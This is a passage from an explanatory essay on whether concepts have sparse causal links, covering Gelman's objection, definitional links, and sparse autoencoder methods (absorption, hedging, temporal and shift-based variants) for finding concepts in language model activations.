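Lake and colleagues also tested whether the graphs predict how people reason. In one task, people judged how strongly a fact about cows and chimps suggests that the same is true of horses. In another, they judged whether a type of artifact found under two American cities was likely to be under a third. The table gives the correlation between the model's predictions and people's judgments for a weak and a strong penalty.

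| Conclusion about | β = 1 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| All mammals | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Minneapolis | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Houston | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| All large American cities | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The sparser graphs were easier to interpret but did not consistently predict people's judgments better. For mammals, both kinds of graph did better than the raw similarities alone, so some structure helped. For cities, the raw similarities and a two-dimensional map did better than the graph. These results are evidence that a preference for few links can produce sensible structures, but not that concepts in people's minds have few links.

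The choice of penalty also affects how sparse a graph looks. For a set of 200 common objects, Lake and colleagues raised the penalty β to 18 to make the graph easier to interpret, so a link had to make the data about 66 million times as probable to be included.

### The objection that no link is exactly zero

The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that any method can find variables in a social system with no direct causal link between them, because there may be none. *Causality and Statistical Learning* (Gelman, 2010) argues that in social science "there are no true zeroes", so anything that could plausibly have an effect has at least a small one. For example, social class may affect how people vote partly through the party they identify with, but Gelman sees no point in testing whether the remaining direct effect is exactly zero.

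Gelman allows some exceptions. An experimenter can create independence by assigning treatments at random, and genes on different chromosomes may have essentially independent effects. People also can't react to information they don't have, so someone buying apples responds to the total price rather than to how much of it is tax.

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued that almost all variables in the "soft" areas of psychology have small but real correlations with each other, which he called the "crud factor". A null hypothesis usually states that two groups don't differ or that two variables are unrelated. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), Meehl called it "quasi-always false" in these areas. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), he gives the crud factor as one reason he considers most reviews of research on weak theories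 nearly impossible to interpret.

The crud factor is compatible with a sparse graph, because indirect links also produce correlations. In the earlier example of ten rooms in a row, all 45 pairs of temperatures are correlated, although only nine pairs are directly linked. Gelman's objection is more serious because it is about the direct links.

One reply is that links close to zero can be treated as zero. A reader argued this in response to a blog post by Gelman (2013) on the "bet on sparsity", the principle that we should assume sparsity because no method could recover a dense model without a great deal of data. Gelman agrees that sparse models are useful, since they can be faster to compute, easier to understand and more stable. A sparse model would be an excellent approximation if social systems had a few large effects and many tiny ones, but Gelman denies that they do. The effects Gelman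 studies range continuously from small to large.

Whether we can ignore weak links depends on how strong they are in total. Suppose 20 variables each have a correlation of 0.15 with an outcome, 5,000 others each have a correlation of 0.01, and all these variables are uncorrelated with one another. The 20 strong variables explain 20 × 0.15² = 45 per cent of the variance, and the weak variables explain 5,000 × 0.01² = 50 per cent. If the weak correlations were 0.001 instead, the weak variables would explain only 0.5 per cent.

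Evidence from economics favours Gelman's view. In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri fitted macroeconomic, microeconomic and financial data with models that could use either few or many predictors. The data usually supported a wide range of models, many with a large number of predictors, rather than a single sparse one.

Weak links also cause a problem for learners that count links. Suppose the robot and the ball that never meet now each affect the other with a strength of 0.01. Their positions then have four links over time, and so do the sum and difference of their positions, so a learner can no longer pick out the true variables by counting links. It can still do so by adding up the strengths of the links, which total 1.42 for the true positions and 1.80 for the sum and difference. Approximate sparsity can be enough in this example, but only if the learner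 measures strength instead of looking for exact zeros.

The objection may also apply less to concepts than to the world. Gelman rejects the idea that some politicians are motivated by greed and others by principle, because almost everyone is motivated by both. But Gelman accepts that people may well divide others up like this when they think about them. The concepts in people's minds could therefore have few links even if the things those concepts refer to are all connected.

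Another reader of Gelman's post suggested that a person may respond to only a few things at a time, but to different things in different situations. Averaging over all situations would then show many links. Like Goyal and Bengio's use of attention, this suggestion supports sparse reasoning in each situation, but not a sparse graph overall.

### Concepts linked by definition

Some concepts are linked because of what they mean. Suppose 10 per cent of a set of pictures show a dog and 30 per cent show an animal. If the two were independent, 3 per cent would show both. But every dog is an animal, so 10 per cent show both, and the dependence is as strong as it could be in the direction from dog to animal.

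Being a dog does not cause something to be an animal. If we bring a dog into an empty room, the room now contains an animal, but this is the same event described in two ways. We also can't test for an effect by making something a dog while preventing it from being an animal. Reichenbach's principle, that every dependence has a causal explanation, therefore applies only to distinct variables.

A factor graph can represent a definitional link, such as the fact that every dog is an animal, by giving a score of zero to "dog but not animal". This is an advantage of Bengio's original assumption over later versions that require a causal graph. But a factor graph of concepts could then be sparse because of definitions, in which case we would learn little about causes from it.

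Definitions are a good source of exact conditional independence. For example, "poodle" and "animal" are independent once we know whether something is a dog, so they need no direct link. If it is a dog, we know that it is an animal, whether or not it is a poodle. If it isn't a dog, we already know that it isn't a poodle. A chain from "poodle" to "dog" to "mammal" to "animal" needs only three links, although all six pairs are dependent.

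WordNet contains many links of this kind, such as "maple is a tree", so efficient definitions partly explain its low number of links. Psychologists once proposed that people store all their knowledge in a similar hierarchy, with "has wings" attached to "bird" instead of to every species. Steyvers and Tenenbaum conclude that this works only for some concepts, such as kinds of animals, and even there mainly for typical members.

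Nested concepts are a problem for methods that learn from interventions on one variable at a time. If someone replaces a dog with a table, "dog", "mammal" and "animal" all change at once. The change is still sparse if we use the single variable mentioned earlier, which represents what kind of thing an object is. "Animal" then has no variable of its own, but a learner could treat the nested words as names for ranges of that variable's values, much as "warm" and "hot" name ranges of temperature.

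## Which assumption fits the concepts found inside language models

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for concepts in these numbers, much as others have used ICA to look for them in word vectors.

Most of them assume that concepts add up. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an image model, whose activations for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball are close to the sum of its activations for each object alone. If concepts add up, each one corresponds to a direction, and a model can store more concepts than there are numbers in its activations by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

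Superposition can make it ambiguous which concepts an activation represents. Suppose a model stores three concepts in two numbers, as directions of equal length 120 degrees apart. The three directions add up to zero, so concept strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) give the same activation. Assuming that few concepts are active at once favours the first.

### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns this assumption into a training objective. For an activation a, it computes

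f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)
â = W_dec f + b_dec,

where σ sets negative numbers to zero. Each number in f is called a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises latent activity. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each token.

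Concepts can be sparsely active without being marginally independent or having a sparse graph. Suppose a model has one concept for each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary, and each concept is active only when its word is the current one. Exactly one concept is active at a time, so activity is very sparse. But the concepts are dependent, because when one is active, all the others are inactive. Their graph is also as dense as possible. Every pair is linked, because if the other 49,998 concepts are inactive, exactly one of the pair must be active.

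A causal graph can also be sparse when the concepts' activations are not. If ten concepts are each active half the time, independently of one another, their graph has no links, but five of them are active on average.

The penalty is still connected to independence, because we can read it as a prior proportional to exp(−λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|), which is a product of separate terms and therefore describes independent latents. However, training only penalizes the latents' total activity. Unlike the β-TCVAE, an SAE has no term that measures how dependent its latents are.

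### Nested concepts and feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows that SAEs make a systematic error when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE should use two latents for it, one for "short" and one for "starts with S". But the SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by putting both concepts into the direction for "short" and switching the "starts with S" latent off.

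In their artificial test, four concepts had perpendicular directions of length one. One concept was active 25 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent. When all four were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer concepts active only when the common one was. We can work out the penalty for this pair, calling the common concept "starts with S" and the rarer one "short":

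| Active concepts | Share of inputs | Activity with separate latents | Activity with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" only | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.05 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

1.41 is the length of the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one. Both codes reconstruct the input exactly, so the wrong one has the lower loss for any positive λ. The trained SAE learned the wrong code for this pair but recovered the two independent concepts.

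The same thing happens in real models. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, a latent seems to represent "starts with S" but stays inactive on "short", where a latent that responds to "short" is active instead. The "short" latent's direction contains only about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the main latent's does, but the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model became much less able to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when they first removed only the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction, which is good evidence that this part was responsible.

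Absorption occurred in every language model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the number of latents or the amount of sparsity did not solve the problem. Because of absorption, a latent that appears to represent "animal" could easily miss dogs.

### Correlated concepts and feature hedging

A different error affects SAEs that have fewer latents than there are concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on two concepts with perpendicular directions. The first concept was active 25 per cent of the time. They varied how often the second was active:

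| Relationship | Second concept active, with the first | Second concept active, without the first | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first concept |
| Nested | 20% | 0% | The first plus some of the second |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | The same, unless the sparsity penalty was strong |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

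The cause is the reconstruction error. Suppose the first concept is active alone in 30 per cent of inputs, both are active in 10 per cent, and the second is never active alone. Consider a latent whose direction is φ degrees from the first concept towards the second. If the SAE has no biases and uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, its average squared error is

0.3 sin²φ + 0.1(1 − sin 2φ).

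A latent for the first concept alone (φ = 0) has an error of 0.100. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when φ is about 17 degrees and the direction contains 0.30 units of the second concept for every unit of the first. A sparsity penalty barely changes this, because the latent is active on the same 40 per cent of inputs either way.

When the SAE was large enough to have a latent for each concept, it recovered both, whether the concepts were positively or negatively correlated. Chanin and colleagues think SAEs for language models are almost certainly too small, since even very large ones miss some concepts.

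One test for hedging in real models added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the concepts the new ones learned, the further training should remove those parts. The test measured how far the old latents' directions shifted along the new ones, beyond the shift along random directions. Hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even those with 65,536 had some. In one case, a new latent responded to web style sheets, and the old latent that changed most responded to an HTML attribute used to link to them.

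Making an SAE larger reduces hedging but increases absorption. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two errors with an SAE whose first few latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own. Adjusting the weight of this requirement gave a nearly perfect result in an artificial test and improved several scores on Gemma, but both errors remained.

Hedging also complicates a common test of SAEs, which is whether two training runs find the same concepts. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that runs may find different concepts even with the same data and model. It defines identifiability as stability between runs because nobody can check the result against the true concepts. Stability is practical to test, but stable concepts can still be wrong. In the example above, every successful run would find the mixture at 17 degrees because it has the lowest error.

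A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes identifiability as a persistent problem for SAEs. Guarantees for older sparse coding methods require the directions of different concepts to be nearly perpendicular. According to the review, this is unlikely in language models, partly because their concepts are correlated. The review describes retraining a model around a fixed SAE whose directions meet the requirement as promising, but this changes the model instead of explaining the original.

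### Independence across a text

Concepts can also depend on what came earlier in a text. A story about a wizard is usually still about the wizard in the next sentence. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that SAEs ignore this. The training objective adds up a separate penalty for each token, so if we read it as a prior over the latents z₁, …, z_T for a text of T tokens, it is

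P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × … × P(z_T).

Under this prior, the concepts at one token are independent of those at every other token, and the number of active concepts has the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end.

The activations of two language models fit neither assumption. The earlier tokens in a 500-token context explained up to 80 per cent of an activation's variance. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations also grew steadily through the text, which suggests that later tokens involve more concepts.

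The prior doesn't force an SAE's latents to be independent over time, because they are computed from activations that are not. To see what SAEs miss in practice, Lubana and colleagues built an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits each activation into a part it can predict from earlier tokens and a new part, and requires only the new part to be sparse. They trained it and several SAEs on a billion tokens' worth of activations from Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction errors were similar. They then separated the activations into slowly and quickly changing components and measured how similar each code was to them, on a scale from 0 to 1:

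| Code | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The predictable part also grouped tokens by the events of a story, while the SAEs mostly grouped them by word. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the SAE codes suggested the misleading reading, while the predictable part suggested the correct one.

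Another test used text generated by a random walk on an invented network of words. Replacing the last word's code with another word's code should make the model predict a neighbour of that other word next. This worked for four of nine words when the predictable part was swapped, and for none when the other codes were.

The predictable part is computed from earlier tokens, while an SAE receives one token at a time, so some of the advantage may come from the extra input rather than from a better assumption. Lubana and colleagues say that the method is only an example and that they did little tuning. The method worked less well in a deep layer of a Llama model, and it still assumes that the new parts are independent over time.

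These results are strong evidence against independence across a text, but not for sparse links, because the predictable part can depend on every earlier token and contain many active latents.

### Pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that few concepts change between two texts, rather than that few are active in each. In its example, one text describes a "pretty pink round matte frame" and another an "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each text involves five concepts, but only three differ.

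If activations are a linear function of concepts, the difference between two activations is

δᶻ = Aδᶜ,

where δᶜ lists the changes in the concepts and A is unknown. The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) encodes and reconstructs δᶻ, with a limit on the average number of non-zero entries in the code. In practice, it limits their total size instead, which is easier to optimise. Concepts that never change within a pair cancel out, so the SSAE doesn't have to represent them.

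Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in gender, a third only in language and a third in both, and the sizes of the changes vary. The correct code has 4/3 non-zero entries on average. A code that used the sum and difference of the two changes would average 2, because both entries would almost always be non-zero. The limit on non-zero entries therefore excludes that code.

Joshi and colleagues prove that an ideal SSAE recovers every changing concept up to order and scale. The proof requires as many latents as changing concepts, and the concepts' directions must be linearly independent. For any two of these concepts, some pairs must also differ in the second but not the first. The concepts can otherwise be correlated, and each pair can differ in all but one of them.

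The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. Suppose instead that every change in gender or language has size 1 and the same sign. A code made of "gender change minus language change" and "language change" then has one non-zero entry when only gender changes, two when only language changes and one when both change. Its average is also 4/3, so sparsity can't exclude it. Concepts with only two values, such as masculine and feminine, don't strictly meet the requirement of continuous variation.

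The tests used the final-layer activations of Gemma 2 2B and a much smaller model, Pythia-70M. Some data sets consisted of 100 to 200 word pairs, such as "king" and "queen". Others were existing collections of text about truthfulness, sycophancy, refusals and people's occupations. The baselines included public SAEs trained on large data sets, SAEs trained on the test data, and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained with concept labels. The scores are average correlations with the true concepts:

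| Data | Gemma: SSAE | Gemma: public SAE | Gemma: probe | Pythia: SSAE | Pythia: public SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| English–French and English–German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
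| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The third row is the test of correlated concepts. The SSAE's advantage there is very large on Gemma but disappears on Pythia, where the difference of 0.01 is much smaller than the variation between runs. The test also doesn't show what would happen with concepts that tend to change together, such as tables and chairs, because each pair changes only one of the two translations.

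Joshi and colleagues don't claim that SSAEs always do better than SAEs. They found that using more latents than there were changing concepts substantially lowered the correlation scores, although it made the directions better at changing a model's activations in the intended way. A user studying ordinary text won't know how many concepts change, so they may use too many latents.

### Concepts that change a model's behaviour

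A related method looks only for concepts that affect a particular behaviour. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters. For accountants and others with medium-income jobs, it answers yes more often if the person is a man. Its behaviour therefore falls into four classes, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

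The central assumption is that, for each concept, changing only that concept can move some example from one class to another. For instance, changing only gender can move an example between the classes of men and women with medium-income jobs, and changing only occupation can move one between the classes of high-income jobs and men with medium-income jobs. The program learns a short code that predicts the class and searches for pairs of examples from two classes whose codes differ in one coordinate, without intervening on the model. The researchers prove that the program recovers the concepts up to order and scale if the assumption holds and the classes depend on the concepts in a log-linear way.

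They tested this on 20,000 real biographies, but simulated the answers so that only occupation and gender affected them. The scores are again average correlations with the true concepts:

| Model | Reconstruction only | Reconstruction and prediction | Sparse differences | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.85 | – |
| Qwen-7B | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.79 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

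The comparison with the SAE is unequal because the new method was trained to predict the behaviour and the SAE was not. Goyal and colleagues therefore also used the true labels to choose the best SAE latent for each concept. Their method still scored higher on a separate measure of disentanglement (0.86, compared with 0.76 for the SAE), but the gap is smaller than it appears in the table.

The researchers also studied Llama's real refusals, using harmful requests, ordinary harmless requests, and harmless requests that sound harmful. The method found two coordinates, which they interpreted as harmfulness and topic. Nobody knows the true concepts in this case, so the result can't confirm the assumption.

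None of the experiments varied the correlation between concepts. Occupation and gender may well be correlated in the biographies, but the scores don't show how much this matters.

Both methods did better than SAEs in most tests, which supports using differences between examples instead of sparse activity alone. But neither set of experiments included ICA or a method that counts links between concepts, so they don't compare independence with a sparse graph. A program could also learn from sparse differences even if every concept were directly linked to every other, as long as the examples differed in the right ways.

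### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make causal claims about a model's internal concepts should state the assumptions behind them. For SAEs, they list four: that the latents match the model's real concepts, that these can't be divided further, that each latent represents one concept, and that no relevant concept is missing. Absorption and hedging are direct evidence against the assumption that each latent represents one concept.

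They propose that a paper should state whether its claim is causal, explain what would justify it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For example, a researcher who claims that a latent represents "starts with S" could check words where the latent is inactive. If "short" is among them, the claim has to be narrower.

Lin and Liu distinguish this from the tests that researchers usually report. If increasing a latent's activity makes a model write about dogs, the latent affects the output, but it may still be a mixture of "dog" and "pet", and another set of latents might have the same effect. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the latents in a larger SAE had no counterpart in a smaller one trained on the same model.

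Their evidence that researchers neglect these assumptions is limited. None of ten selected papers had a section on the assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Two people then coded 30 papers and found no such section, but they couldn't have seen one because they read only titles, abstracts and publication details. They agreed on how much each paper disclosed in only 57 per cent of cases.

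The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Joshi and colleagues already number their assumptions, so we can see that two-valued concepts don't strictly satisfy them. One objection is that such lists may become a formality. Lin and Liu accept this risk and want reviewers to look for tests that could fail.

### The model's concepts and the user's

Identifiability doesn't guarantee that a recovered variable matches a human concept. Klindt and colleagues treat interpretability as an optional extra assumption that a person could predict how changing a variable would affect the input.

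Sparse codes are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. Klindt and colleagues describe experiments with word vectors in which people had to find the word that didn't belong in a group. When the groups came from sparse codes, accuracy rose from 57 to 71 per cent in one experiment and from 46 to 92 per cent in another. But people can agree on a name for a latent, such as "starts with S", even when the latent covers only part of that concept.

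The difference can also be in the model itself. Suppose a model refuses requests that contain alarming words, whether or not they are dangerous. A perfect method would recover a variable for alarming words. A researcher who labelled it "harmfulness" would expect the model to refuse a dangerous request in polite language, but the model might comply.

In Gemma, a simple probe trained with labels matched people's concept of sycophancy almost perfectly, while the best method without labels reached a correlation of 0.71. The activations contained the information, but no unsupervised method isolated it in a single coordinate. A user who already knows which concept matters may do better by collecting labels for it. Unsupervised methods are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label.
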